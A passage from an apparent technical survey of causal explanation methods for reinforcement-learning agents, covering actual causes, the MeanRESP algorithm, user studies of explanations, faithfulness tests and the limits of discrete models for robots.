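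Madumal and colleagues accept this objection in their 2020 paper. They write that because the structural equations model the environment and not the policy, the resulting explanations show what makes an action worthwhile but not what led the agent to pick it. They therefore added the decision tree, which at least describes the policy. But a tree can reproduce the agent's choices while relying on different variables. If the corridor's warning light were on exactly when the floor was wet, a tree that split on the light would perfectly copy a policy that responded to the floor.

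Yu and colleagues instead train the agent on the same causal model that they use to explain its decisions, which they argue makes the explanations more faithful to the agent's intention. This is an advantage. If the model has no arrow from workers to money, an agent that learned only from that model's rollouts can't have learned to build workers for the income, and the explanations won't give income as its reason for building them.

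The reply applies to the StarCraft example but not to the Lunar Lander example, where the causal model was fitted to the behaviour of a policy that had already been trained. Even for StarCraft, the reply is incomplete. The agent trains on rollouts from the model but chooses its actions with a separate policy network that doesn't use the model. That network may have learned to respond to a variable that was only correlated with the right one in the rollouts. The program also revises the causal graph during training, so the final graph may differ from the one in use when the agent learned a particular behaviour.

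The objection is weaker for an agent that calculates each choice from an explicit model, as a planner does. The steps of that calculation are the agent's reasons, and we can analyse them directly.

### What counts as an actual cause

To pick out the steps that mattered, we need to define when a fact causes an event in a particular case. The simplest test is whether the event would not have happened without the fact. This test fails when two causes are present and each is sufficient on its own. Suppose a robot drives slowly if a wet-floor sign is up or a humidity alarm is on, and today both are true. The robot would still drive slowly without the sign because of the alarm, and without the alarm because of the sign, so by this test neither is a cause.

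Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl solved this by allowing the test to change other facts as well, within limits. Their definition has several versions. In the one that Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, adopt, a set of variables X with values x is a weak cause of an event if it meets these conditions:

- X really has the values x, and the event really happens.
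- There are other variables W, called witnesses, such that changing both X and W to some alternative values prevents the event.
- With X back at x, the event still happens when we give all of W, or any part of W, those alternative values. This must remain true if we hold any of the remaining variables at their original values.

A weak cause X is an actual cause if no smaller part of X meets the conditions. The sign is an actual cause, with the alarm as its witness, because when the alarm is off, the robot still drives slowly if the sign is up but drives fast if it is down. By the same reasoning, the alarm is also an actual cause. The sign and the alarm together are a weak cause but not an actual one, because the sign alone meets the conditions.

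The last condition rules out cases where changing the witnesses alone would change the outcome. Without it, we could change the parcel's colour along with the witnesses (the sign and the alarm), see the robot speed up, and wrongly count the colour as a cause of its slow driving.

Hana Chockler and Halpern added a measure of responsibility, 1 / (1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to show that a cause matters. The sign and the alarm each have a responsibility of 1/2, because each requires one other change. If only the sign were up, its responsibility would be 1. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so they aren't shares of the blame.

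### Treating the agent's calculation as a causal model

Nashed and Goldman (2022) first applied these definitions to MDPs in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, and the 2025 paper extends the framework. The event to be explained is that the policy selects a certain action in a certain state. The causal model describes the calculation that leads to this choice, whereas Madumal and colleagues model the game. The framework uses two such models.

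The variables in the model for the current state are the state's components, such as a robot's position and battery level. The rewards, transition probabilities and policy stay fixed. The model supports explanations of the form "I did this because my battery is low".

In the model of the agent's view of the world, the state stays fixed and the variables are the rewards, the transition probabilities and the values of future states. The equations are those of value iteration, so changing a reward changes the calculated values and may change the best action. This model supports explanations such as "I did this because repairs are expensive". Its arrows run in the opposite direction from those of the environment, because the agent uses the values of later states to choose its current action, while in the environment the current action affects later states.

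Nashed and colleagues illustrate the framework with a robot on a grid that has four goals with different rewards. The robot knows its position, the number of steps until it breaks down, and whether its square is normal, hazardous or suitable for repairs. Here are some of the causes that the method finds, with their responsibility scores:

| Decision | Type of cause | Causes found |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for repairs | Current state | Square suitable for repairs (0.64) |
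| Go left with two steps until breakdown | Current state | Time until breakdown (0.85), position (0.68), normal square (0.60) |
| Go left at a junction | Rewards | Reward at goal 3 (0.55), reward at goal 1 (0.30) |
| The same, if repairs earn 2 points instead of costing 1 | Rewards | Reward at goal 3 (0.55) |
| The same as the third row | Transition probabilities | Chance of each result when going right (0.66) and when going left (0.56) |

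The second decision shows why time appears as a cause. A goal worth 90 points is nearby, but the robot would break down on the way if it went there directly.

The fourth row shows a mistake in the task's design. When repairs earn points, the robot's best plan is to keep returning for service, so it never visits goal 1 and that goal's reward is no longer a cause. An engineer who expected the robot to head for goal 1 would have reason to check the rewards.

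None of these explanations accounts for how an action turned out, a limit that Nashed and colleagues state. If moving left can take the robot to either of two places, the method can explain why the robot chose to go left, but not why it ended up in one place rather than the other.

### Exact and approximate algorithms

The exact algorithm arranges the calculation in layers, with the decision in the last layer and every arrow running from one layer to the next. It starts at the decision and finds every set of variables in the previous layer that causes it. It then finds the causes of those variables one layer further back, and continues until it reaches the variables the user asked about. Finally, it discards every cause that contains a smaller cause.

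This works for any MDP with a finite number of steps, because a state can have a separate node for each time step. The rewards and probabilities must come from a finite set of values. When the process has no fixed end, Nashed and colleagues cut it off after a chosen number of steps and remove the arrows that would create loops, which makes the result approximate.

The amount of computation grows very quickly because the algorithm goes through sets of variables and every combination of their values. In the worst case, with |S| states and |A| actions, the largest term for the last layer alone is 2 to the power 3.5 × |S| × |A|. For the row of four squares with two moves, that is 2²⁸, or about 270 million. Nashed and colleagues say that the bound is very loose in practice, and they reduce the work by using general rules where they exist. If the same chance of slipping applies on every square,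 the algorithm needs to vary only that one number instead of each transition probability separately.

For most purposes they use a simpler algorithm, MeanRESP, which tests candidates directly:

1. Pick a set of variables as the candidate cause.
2. Pick a set of witnesses, starting with none, and give them alternative values.
3. Check that changing the witnesses, or any part of them, leaves the action unchanged. If it doesn't, try other witnesses or values.
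4. Now change the candidate as well, and record what fraction of its possible values leads to a different action.
5. Average these fractions over all the witnesses and values tried, and divide by 1 plus the number of witnesses.

A candidate with a score above zero is a weak cause. The score is also more informative than 1 / (1 + the number of witnesses), because it is higher when more of the alternatives would have changed the decision.

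When there are too many combinations to check, MeanRESP can try a random sample. The sampled version never reports a false cause, because a score rises above zero only if the algorithm finds a case that meets the definition. It can miss a real cause, but the probability of missing one with true score ρ after n samples is at most (1 − ρ)ⁿ. For a true score of 0.05, this bound is about 8% after 50 samples and 0.6% after 100.

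MeanRESP only requires querying the policy for its action in a given state, so it also works on a neural network. It answers the objection about the agent's reasons better than a surrogate tree does, because it tests the policy itself. However, for a policy network it can show only which parts of the current state matter, because the network has no readable rewards or transition probabilities to vary.

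The tests can also create states that never occur. The model for the current state has no arrows between the state's components, so MeanRESP changes one and leaves the rest unchanged, even if they always change together. For example, it might test a StarCraft agent on a state with barracks but no supply depots, which the game doesn't allow. We may learn little about a trained network's ordinary decisions from its response to such a state.

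For effects far in the future, Nashed and colleagues use a shortcut. They rate the influence of a possible next state s′ by the share of the current state's value that comes from it:

influence of s′ = |V(s′) T(s, π(s), s′)| / |V(s)|

The program keeps only the most influential states at each step and repeats the process from those states. At the grid robot's junction, it picks goal 1 as the most influential destination, although going left leads to goal 2 with a probability of 0.6. The explanation is therefore "to have a chance at goal 1", a reason that an explanation based only on the most likely course of events would have missed. The influence measure is a rule of thumb and doesn't follow the definition of a cause.

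### Why the corridor robot drives slowly

Nashed and colleagues say that sampled MeanRESP could in theory be applied to POMDPs, but they don't test this. The corridor example is small enough to work out by hand. We treat the robot's belief that the floor is wet as the state. We already know that the two speeds are equally good when this belief is 1/7, or about 0.143. The robot's belief is 0.3, so it drives slowly, but it would drive fast if its belief were below 1/7. The belief is therefore an actual cause of the decision and needs no witnesses.

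We can test the arrival chances in the same way, by changing one number at a time and leaving the others alone:

| Number | Actual value | The robot would drive fast if it were | Share of values from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the floor is wet | 0.3 | below 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Arrival chance, slow on a dry floor | 0.8 | below 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Arrival chance, fast on a wet floor | 0.1 | above 0.467 | 0.533 |
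| Arrival chance, slow on a wet floor | 0.7 | below 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Arrival chance, fast on a dry floor | 0.9 | no value is enough | 0 |

The last number is still a cause, but only with a witness, meaning a change to another number. If fast trips on wet floors succeeded with probability 0.4, the robot would still drive slowly, but raising the arrival chance for fast trips on dry floors from 0.9 to 1 would then make it drive fast.

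If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely alternatives, the last column gives the MeanRESP scores for the causes that need no witness. The belief has the lowest of these scores, although most people would probably give it as the reason for the decision. The arrival chances are permanent features of the corridor, while the belief can change from one trip to the next. A high score means that many of the permitted alternatives would have changed the decision, not that the cause is the most useful one to mention.

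The scores also depend on which alternatives the modeller permits. If the belief could only lie between 0 and 0.5, its score would double to 0.286. Any positive reward for arriving on time leads to the same choice, so this reward isn't a cause if it has to be positive. If it may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, half of the alternatives make being late better for the robot, and the reward gets a score of 0.5. The grid robot's rewards could range from −100 to 100, and the reward at goal 4 was not a cause partly because it was already at the maximum.

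The threshold is more useful to a person than the score. The robot can fully explain why it is going slowly by saying, "There is a 30% chance that the floor is wet, and I drive fast only if the chance is below 14%." The listener also learns what would change the decision, such as evidence that somebody has just dried the floor.

### Dividing responsibility among agents

When several agents contribute to a result, a user may want to know which of them was responsible. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic address this question for teams in which each agent sees only part of the situation. Their SCM models the agents' behaviour over time, including observations, actions and rewards. They consider what would have happened if the agents had acted differently, so they explain outcomes rather than the choices that Nashed and colleagues explain.

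Suppose a cleaning robot left the corridor wet, the delivery robot drove fast, and the parcel was late. We assume that all the arrival chances depend on one shared noise term u₃, as in the original corridor model. A fast trip on a wet floor is late if u₃ is at least 0.1, and this leaves three possibilities:

- If u₃ is between 0.1 and 0.7, either a dry floor or a lower speed would have prevented the delay. Both robots are causes, each with a responsibility of 1. This has a probability of 0.667.
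- If u₃ is between 0.7 and 0.9, a lower speed would not have helped, but a dry floor would. Only the cleaning robot is a cause. This has a probability of 0.222.
- If u₃ is 0.9 or above, the parcel would have been late whatever the robots did. Neither is a cause. This has a probability of 0.111.

Under other noise models that fit the same data, the probability that the delivery robot's speed made the difference could be as high as 0.778. Any division of responsibility for an outcome therefore also depends on which of these noise models is assumed.

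The formula for responsibility also creates a bad incentive, because an agent can lower its responsibility for one mistake by making another. Suppose the delivery robot makes two mistakes, either of which would have made the parcel late. The parcel would have been on time only if both mistakes were undone, so each has a responsibility of 1/2, whereas a single mistake would have had a responsibility of 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues extend the definitions to account for an agent's ability to manipulate its own responsibility in ways like this.

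### Choosing between the two procedures

The choice of explanation depends mainly on what the listener wants to know. A causal chain is better for someone who doesn't understand what an action is for. For example, a new StarCraft player who wonders why anyone would build a supply depot needs to hear that it makes barracks and marines possible. A list of the facts that determined the agent's decision wouldn't help much, because the player doesn't know how those facts are connected to winning.

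Actual causes are better for a person who knows what the actions do but expected a different choice. The corridor robot's operator already knows that driving slowly is safer on a wet floor, and wants to know why the robot is doing it today. An engineer looking for a fault also needs actual causes, because a chain would show a sensible purpose even if a programming error were making the robot drive slowly.

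The choice of explanation method also depends on which models are available. With a causal graph of the environment but no access to the agent, only causal chains are possible, and the explanation should present them as benefits of the action, not as the agent's reasons. With a policy network but no graph, MeanRESP can find the relevant parts of the current state. With an explicit planner, one can use both methods and also test the planner's rewards and probabilities.

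The two procedures can be combined by using actual causes to select what to mention and a causal chain to connect it to the goal. For the corridor robot, the combined explanation is "The floor may be wet, and wet floors make fast trips late, so I am driving slowly to arrive on time." Neither procedure is enough to determine whether a failed trip would have succeeded at another speed. This requires an explicit counterfactual with its assumptions about the noise stated.

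## Testing whether the explanations are correct and useful

An explanation can fit everything an agent does and satisfy a listener, but still be false. For example, a robot may drive slowly because its manufacturer limited its speed, even though caution about wet floors would explain the same behavior. We therefore need separate tests of whether a model predicts the agent's actions, whether an explanation gives the agent's real reasons, and whether the explanation helps a person.

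### Predicting the agent's next action

Madumal and colleagues tested in six environments whether their action influence models could predict an agent's next action. These models describe the environment, not the agent, so they need an extra rule to predict a choice. The rule uses each equation to predict a variable's next value, then picks the action with the largest predicted change from the current value, on the assumption that a good agent takes the action that makes the biggest difference.

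*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* later compared this rule with a small decision tree that learns to copy the agent's choices:

| Environment | Actions | Accuracy of the equations (linear regression) | Accuracy of the decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified StarCraft | 4 | 94.7% | 97.4% |
| Cartpole | 2 | 83.8% | 96.8% |
| Mountain Car | 3 | 69.7% | 88.7% |
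| Lunar Lander | 4 | 68.4% | 72.8% |
| Taxi | 6 | 68.2% | 82.4% |
| BipedalWalker | 4 continuous controls | 56.9% | 68.0% |

BipedalWalker is a simulated two-legged robot whose joint motors accept any force within a range. An action influence model needs separate equations for each action, but the agent almost never repeats an action exactly, so there would be too little data to fit them. The prediction rule would also have no finite list of actions to choose from. Grouping the forces into a few classes would solve both problems, but the model would then not distinguish a gentle push from a hard one in the same class.

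The rule also works poorly with discrete actions. If a model of the corridor included the distance covered, the rule would probably predict that the robot always drives fast, because driving fast changes the distance most. Replacing linear regression with a neural network changed the accuracy by less than four percentage points in every environment, which suggests that the form of the equations isn't the main problem.

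Even the 94.7% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent took its most common action. If it trained marines on 90% of steps, always guessing "train marines" would be 90% accurate.

The decision tree did better in all six environments, although it contains no causal information. It learns directly from the agent's choices, which helps when the task is to predict them. High accuracy therefore isn't evidence that a model has the right causal structure.

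Zhang and colleagues tested their local causal graphs in a similar way. They predicted the agent's action from each of its parents in the graph, then averaged the predictions, weighted by the strengths of the arrows. Accuracy was 86.0% in a small version of MicroRTS, compared with 80.3% for a decision tree and 75.3% for a linear model. In Cartpole, the decision tree was more accurate, at 94.1% against 91.4%.

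Two features of this test favour the causal graphs. Zhang and colleagues left out every state in which the graph gave the action no parents, so the score excludes cases where the graph can't help predict the action. Their predictions also come from sums of many regression trees, a more powerful method than a single tree or a linear model. To find out whether the graph itself helps, they would need to compare these predictions with those from the same method without a graph.

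### Do causal explanations help people predict the agent?

Madumal and colleagues also ran a study with 120 participants in the United States, whom they recruited through an online work platform and divided evenly between four conditions. One group watched the StarCraft agent without explanations. Another received "relevant variable" explanations, which state that an action is likely to increase a certain variable. The third group received standard causal explanations, and the fourth received detailed causal explanations, whose graph broke actions down into smaller ones.

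Participants first watched five 15-second clips. The groups with explanations could ask why the agent took an action or why it didn't take another, and they saw each answer next to the relevant part of a graph. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. In four of these, the behaviour followed a causal chain from the earlier clips, but with different numbers. The other four required participants to combine several chains. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong prediction earned 0, for a maximum of 16.

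| Condition | Mean score | p-value against relevant variables | p-value against no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 0.034 | 0.006 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 0.316 | 0.097 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | – | 0.930 |
| No explanation | 8.53 | – | – |

The p-values come from the paper's table. The text swaps the two values for the causal condition, but a second analysis in the paper agrees with the table.

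The causal explanations did better than both baselines, but the detailed causal explanations did better than neither. The difference between the two causal conditions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.735), so these results don't show that the extra detail did any harm.

A participant who always answered "I don't know" would score 8, so the group without explanations did little better. The means hardly changed when Madumal and colleagues gave no points for "I don't know". On that scoring, the causal group averaged about 5.5 correct predictions out of eight and the group without explanations averaged 4.2, a benefit of a little over one correct prediction per person.

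We can't tell whether participants learned about this agent or about the game. The causal graph shows which buildings make which units possible, and knowing that would help a newcomer predict any sensible player. Participants who asked for more explanations didn't score higher (p = 0.33), although some may have stopped asking once they understood.

Participants rated the causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variable ones, by 0.7 to 1.0 points on a five-point scale. Their ratings of how well they understood the agent didn't differ significantly between the two, even though their predictions did. Trust didn't change significantly on any of the four measures. Madumal and colleagues suggest that the agent may not be a trustworthy StarCraft player. If so, the trust result doesn't count against the explanations, because a good explanation of a poor agent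 shouldn't make people trust the agent more.

### Explanations that name the next action

The distal method adds the action that the agent is likely to take later, with a phrase such as "to enable an attack". In a second study, 90 people each saw three StarCraft scenarios, with a different type of explanation for each. In the first two scenarios, they predicted the agent's next action. In the third, which was collaborative, they chose their own action to help the agent build a series of structures.

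| Share of correct answers | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Rescuing a lost unit | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Collaborating with the agent | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The distal explanations were significantly better than the causal ones only in the collaborative scenario (p < 0.001). The paper does not establish why. One possibility is that a person who has to support the agent mainly needs to know what it will do next, which the distal explanation provides.

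The study also weakens the earlier result for ordinary causal explanations. They did better than no explanation only in the fighting scenario, the one closest to the original study. Even there, the p-value was 0.019 when the analysis treated every answer as independent, and 0.056 in a t-test on the participants' scores.

Zhang and colleagues ran a much smaller study with eight experienced strategy-game players. Each player predicted what would happen next in MicroRTS, once with the local causal graph and once with a standard measure of how much each feature mattered. All eight predictions were correct with the graph, compared with four of eight with the standard measure. Even if we treat these as 16 independent answers, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe the evidence as exploratory.

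### Which explanations people prefer

Nashed and colleagues measured preferences instead of predictions in two studies with roughly 200 people each. Participants watched clips of a simulated car on a motorway. In the first study, they ranked seven explanations of each manoeuvre by how much they thought each explanation would help someone understand the manoeuvre. Four explanations came from the causal method and three from older rules of thumb, and all used the same sentence template.

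For each kind of information, people preferred the causal explanation to the older one. In one example, the older method's only explanation for a move to the right was that the car was in the left lane. The causal method added that a collision in that lane was about two seconds away and that the right lane was empty.

The content of an explanation mattered as well as the method used to generate it. Explanations from an older method that were based on the current state ranked above causal explanations based on rewards or transition probabilities. A designer who switched to causal analysis but reported rewards could therefore produce explanations that people like less.

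In the second study, Nashed and colleagues told half the participants that they were passengers and the other half that they could take control of the car. The two groups differed significantly only in how they rated explanations that referred to possible future states. Ratings of trust and understanding were strongly correlated, at about 0.68.

Neither study tested whether the explanations improved anyone's understanding. Nashed and colleagues leave that to future work. They also warn that self-reported trust is a weak measure and that the driving clips weren't very realistic.

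### Showing what the world would have had to be like

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim et al., 2025) tested a different kind of explanation, a picture of the situation in which the agent would have done what the user wanted. The agent is a version of DreamerV3 with a second, "reverse" world model, which predicts the previous state from an action and the state that followed it.

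To answer "why didn't you do that instead?", the program works in two steps:

1. The ordinary model predicts the state that the user's preferred action would have led to.
2. The reverse model takes this predicted state and the preferred action, and generates an image of the state that would normally have come before them.

Singh and colleagues train the reverse model on the same recorded experience as the ordinary one, but in reverse order and without the rewards.

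The researchers tested the explanations on 70 people. Agents made coffee in a small game world with made-up recipes, some with ingredients such as lava. The researchers deliberately overfitted each agent to one layout, then removed, moved or blocked an object so that the agent failed. All participants watched a video of the failure and saw four snapshots from it. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw, next to each snapshot, an image of what the agent had expected. Participants then identified the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being correct.

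| What the researchers changed | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved a necessary object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Blocked a necessary object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed a necessary object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The explanation group also reported higher satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and took about the same time. The explanations raised the overall share of correct answers by 38 percentage points, about as much as the distal explanations did in the collaborative StarCraft scenario. However, this task was easier to help with because each agent knew only one layout. The generated image therefore closely resembled the room before anybody changed it, and participants could find the cause by comparing two images. A plain screenshot of the original room might have helped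 just as much, but the study didn't test this.

In the first row, the agent depended on an object unrelated to the recipe, so people could not predict its behaviour from common sense. People most need an explanation in cases like this, yet nearly three quarters of those who had one still gave the wrong answer.

A picture from a reverse model can also mislead users about the agent's reasons. Suppose a corridor robot chooses its speed by tossing a coin. After a slow trip, a user asks why it didn't drive fast and arrive on time. Since 95% of the robot's fast, on-time trips were on dry floors, the reverse model would most likely show a dry floor. The user would conclude that the robot slowed down because of water, even though the floor didn't affect its choice. Running the agent's policy on the generated state would reveal the mistake, because the robot would still drive slowly half the time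 on the dry floor.

### Why stable explanations can be wrong

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, the December 2025 survey, includes an experiment on the quality of causal explanations. It trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. The importance of a variable is how strongly the predicted next state responds to a small change in it. The survey then measures how much these scores vary between similar states:

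| Variance of the scores | Causal | Random | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.003 | 0.076 | 96% |
| Lunar Lander | 0.023 | 0.074 | 68% |

The average reduction is 82%. The survey concludes that causal explanations are more trustworthy than correlational ones, but the experiment includes no correlational method. The survey describes its baseline both as random and as giving every variable the same importance. Equal scores wouldn't vary, so the baseline was probably a set of random numbers. Numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 0.083, which is close to the figures in the table.

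Almost any non-random method will be more stable than random numbers. A method that always gave the cart's colour as the reason would have zero variance and score better on stability than the causal one. A correct explanation should also change sharply when the agent's reasons do. The corridor robot switches speed when its belief in a wet floor passes 14%, so beliefs of 13% and 15% need different explanations.

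A more basic problem is that the scores come from the model of the environment. The formula doesn't include the agent's policy, so two agents with opposite policies would get the same scores in the same state. The survey points out that the pole's angle ranked first in CartPole, as physics would suggest. That result is sensible, but it explains little about why an agent moved the cart.

In another experiment from the same survey, researchers gave a CartPole agent eight extra inputs that hinted at the best action during training. When they replaced the hints with noise, the agent's average score fell from 416 to 15, so it had clearly been relying on them. The hints have no effect on how the pole moves, so an explanation of this agent based on an accurate model of the physics would wrongly list the pole's angle as important and the hints as irrelevant.

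### What a decisive test would look like

The experiment that replaced the hints with noise worked because it changed what the agent received and then measured what the agent did. The same approach can test an explanation. For example, three corridor robots might all drive slowly on an ordinary trip, when the warning light is on and they believe there is a 30% chance that the floor is wet. The first chooses its speed based on that belief, the second obeys the light, and the third can't drive fast.

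| Robot | Ordinary trip | Belief cut to 10%, light on | Belief 30%, light off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses by belief | slow | fast | slow |
| Obeys the light | slow | slow | fast |
| Limited to low speed | slow | slow | slow |

The explanation "there is a 30% chance of a wet floor, and I drive fast only below 14%" perfectly predicts how all three robots behave on ordinary trips. The two edits show that it is true only of the first robot. The edit that should make no difference is important because an explanation can also be wrong by leaving out something that affects the decision.

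Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a benchmark on this principle. They study explanations written by language models, not causal world models, but the test doesn't depend on how the explanations are produced. They trained three agents in the survival game Crafter with different rewards, so that one seeks diamonds, one hoards items, and one avoids attacking monsters. A language-model evaluator reads an explanation and derives five predictions from it, each stating what action the agent should take after a specific change to the state. The benchmark makes each change and runs the agent's real policy. The score is the share of predictions that are correct.

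A language model that explained the agents without any special tools scored only 0.14, although its answers scored 0.99 for fluency and 0.98 for relevance. An explanation can therefore read very well and still be wrong about the agent, which is a problem for studies that rely on ratings. Kim and colleagues' method scored 0.46. It breaks a draft explanation into separate claims, tests the doubtful ones on the policy, and removes those that fail. A version that reconsidered its draft without running the policy scored 0.18, so the improvement came from the tests and not from rewriting.

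Each explanation is tested on predictions derived from its own claims, so the score of 0.46 isn't the share of true statements. An explanation that claims little may get easier tests than one that claims a lot. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend reading the score together with a measure of how informative the explanation is.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that existing criteria disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful. It traces this disagreement to three choices: which cases to compare, how to assess each comparison, and how to combine the results. A decisive test would have to set all three before anyone sees the explanations. It should also use only changes that could really happen, such as drying the floor or unscrewing the bulb.

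Testing claims about an agent's goals takes more than changing its environment. If arriving on time and saving battery favour the same speed in every state, no change to the floor can show which goal makes a robot drive slowly. With an explicit planner, we can change the reward and rerun the calculation, but a trained network has no reward to edit. The best test is to train several agents on different known rewards, as Kim and colleagues did, and check whether the explanation method can distinguish them. If an explanation of the diamond-seeking agent works equally well for the agent that avoids fighting, it contains only general knowledge of the game.

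MeanRESP comes closest to passing this kind of test among the methods that explain a decision with a causal model. It queries the real policy, so each cause it finds in the current state has already passed such a test. Causal chains have not been tested this way. Zhang and colleagues simulated the production of more heavy units in MicroRTS and saw one destroy an enemy unit, as their graph predicted, but this tested the effect of having more units, not the policy's reasons for building them. They state that their graphs aren't meant to recover the agent's internal reasoning. The StarCraft studies show that causal chains can help people predict an agent, but they don't show whether the chains contain its reasons.

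## Where closed, discrete models depart from the physical world

The corridor model gives the floor two possible values, wet and dry, but a real floor has puddles of different depths and may also have oil or a loose cable on it. A discrete model allows each variable only a limited number of values, so the corridor model represents both a thin film of water and a deep puddle as wet. The corridor model is also closed, meaning that the modeller fixed its variables and their possible values in advance, so it can't represent the oil or the cable. A model can have either limit without the other.

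Two block-stacking systems come closer to real robots than most of the work so far. In *Why did I fail?* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022), a robot uses a model learned from simulated stacking to explain why a cube fell off. In *A Causal Bayesian Network and Probabilistic Programming Based Reasoning Framework* (Cannizzaro, Groom and colleagues, 2024), a robot chooses where to put the next block on a tower by simulating what would happen.

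| System | Variables | Actions | Values | Causal graph | Tested in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues | 9 in StarCraft | 4 | Numbers, such as counts of units | Drawn by hand | Simulation |
| Yu and colleagues | 7 in Lunar Lander, 6 in StarCraft | 2 continuous throttles; 5 choices of what to build | Mixed | Learned | Simulation |
| Li and colleagues | 2 to 6 balls, plus their hidden properties | Moving or removing a ball | Continuous | Assumed | Simulation |
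| Cannizzaro and Kunze | Position (12 cells) and heading error (3 values) | 4 | Discrete | Given | Simulation |
| Ceriscioli and Mohan | Any fixed number | Any finite number | Discrete | Given | No experiments |
| Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro | 6 | Stacking one cube | Continuous offsets cut into intervals | Learned | Simulation and two real robots |
| Cannizzaro and colleagues | Position, size and mass of each block | 25 candidate positions | Continuous | Given | Simulation and one real robot |

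The models of Cannizzaro and Kunze and of Ceriscioli and Mohan are discrete, and Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's is partly so, but those of Yu and colleagues and of Li and colleagues are not. A fixed list of variables is much more common. Even Li and colleagues, who start from images, choose the number of object slots before training. Cannizzaro and colleagues come closest to an exception, since their user can change the number and sizes of the blocks without retraining, but every object still has to be a block with the listed properties.

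### Too many states

A rigid object's pose takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, so six objects need 36. Dividing each number's range into ten bins gives 10³⁶ states. These bins are still coarse, since on a table one metre wide each position bin would be 10 cm across, twice the width of the cubes that Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro stack. If the objects move, the state must also include their velocities, because the next position depends on them. This brings the total to 72 numbers and 10⁷² states.

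Factoring the state helps, but the tables can still be too large to fill in practice. If each pose number depends only on the poses of its own object and one neighbour, its table has 10¹² rows for each action. A simulator that produced a thousand transitions per second and never repeated a row would need about 32 years to fill the rows for one action.

Cannizzaro and Kunze had to learn only 106 parameters for their grid because they assumed that a move shifts the robot in the same way from every cell except the one beside the magnet. They acknowledge that the assumption may not suit other kinds of state, and that the full transition function has |S| × |A| × |S| entries. For their grid, that is only 576. Objects on a table break the assumption, because a block that slides freely stops when it meets another block.

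How much the size matters depends on the planner. The method that Ceriscioli and Mohan rely on uses α-vectors, each of which contains a number for every state, so it cannot handle 10³⁶ states. A planner that samples scenarios can work with very large state spaces because it never lists the states.

Equations avoid the problem more directly. One equation, "new position = old position + velocity × time", covers every position, which is why the continuous models in the table can be small. But the graph still has to be found, and the running time of Yu and colleagues' discovery method grows with the cube of the number of variables. Going from 7 variables to 72 would multiply it by about 1,100.

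### Thresholds inside a bin

A uniform 6 cm block on the edge of a shelf tips when it overhangs by more than 3 cm, because its centre of mass is then past the edge. Suppose a model puts all overhangs from 2 to 4 cm in one bin. The exact overhang determines whether a block tips, but the model records only the bin. If all overhangs in the bin are equally common, the fitted model will give each block in it a 50% chance of tipping.

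Binning the overhang breaks the Markov assumption over several steps, though it looks harmless for one. A block that overhangs by 2.5 cm and stands now will keep standing, so its past helps predict its future even when we know its current bin. The model doesn't use this history and samples whether the block stands anew at each step. After five steps, it gives a 3% chance that the block is still standing, when the correct figure is 50%.

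Discretization also distorts counterfactuals. If a robot leaves a block overhanging by 3.2 cm and the block falls, the discrete model attributes the fall to noise, wrongly implying that the same placement might have worked had the noise been different.

The modeller could move the boundary to 3 cm, which works for this block. But no single set of bins suits every block, because a 5 cm block tips at 2.5 cm and a weight on one side changes the threshold again.

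Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro divide each continuous variable into intervals with equal numbers of samples because many algorithms for learning a graph don't let a continuous variable be a parent of a discrete one. Those algorithms could otherwise miss the arrow from a cube's offset to whether it ended up on top. The simulated offsets were spread evenly from −3 to 3 cm. With five intervals, for instance, the highest would run from 1.8 to 3 cm and contain the 2.5 cm threshold, so the model couldn't distinguish offsets on either side of the threshold within that interval. The learned model was 70% accurate on real robots. Intervals may account for some of the errors, but the simulation also left out the rotation that a gripper's motors give to a cube, and the accuracy figure doesn't separate the two effects.

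The corridor model may also omit a threshold, in this case in water depth. Fast trips on wet floors succeed with probability 0.1. Perhaps one wet floor in ten has only a thin film of water, where fast trips always succeed, and on the rest they always fail. The two-valued model is then right about the first trip. But if that trip succeeds, a second fast trip on the same floor is certain to succeed, while the model still gives it a probability of 0.1.

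A model with continuous variables can still depart from the physical world. Yu and colleagues predict each real-valued variable with a normal distribution, which has a single peak. If, given the model's inputs, a block is equally likely to stay flat (0°) or fall on its side (90°), the best-fitting normal distribution peaks at 45°, an angle at which the block never rests. An imagined rollout would then continue from a block balanced on its edge.

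### Contact switches arrows on and off

One ball changes another's path only while they touch. With six balls, there are 30 possible arrows from one ball's current state to another's next state, and at most moments none is active. A graph with all 30 arrows is never wrong, but it doesn't show which ball caused a particular change in path. Omitting an arrow makes the predictions wrong whenever that pair of balls collides.

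Li and colleagues take the dense option. Their network can learn that distant balls barely influence each other, but it has no graph a user could read.

The action influence model uses different arrows for different actions, which seems closer to what contact requires, but the weights that Yu and colleagues use to select the arrows depend only on the action. Under "push left", a second block gets the same weight in the first block's equation whether it is touching the first block or at the other end of the table. Explanations of this action built from those weights would either always mention the second block or never mention it.

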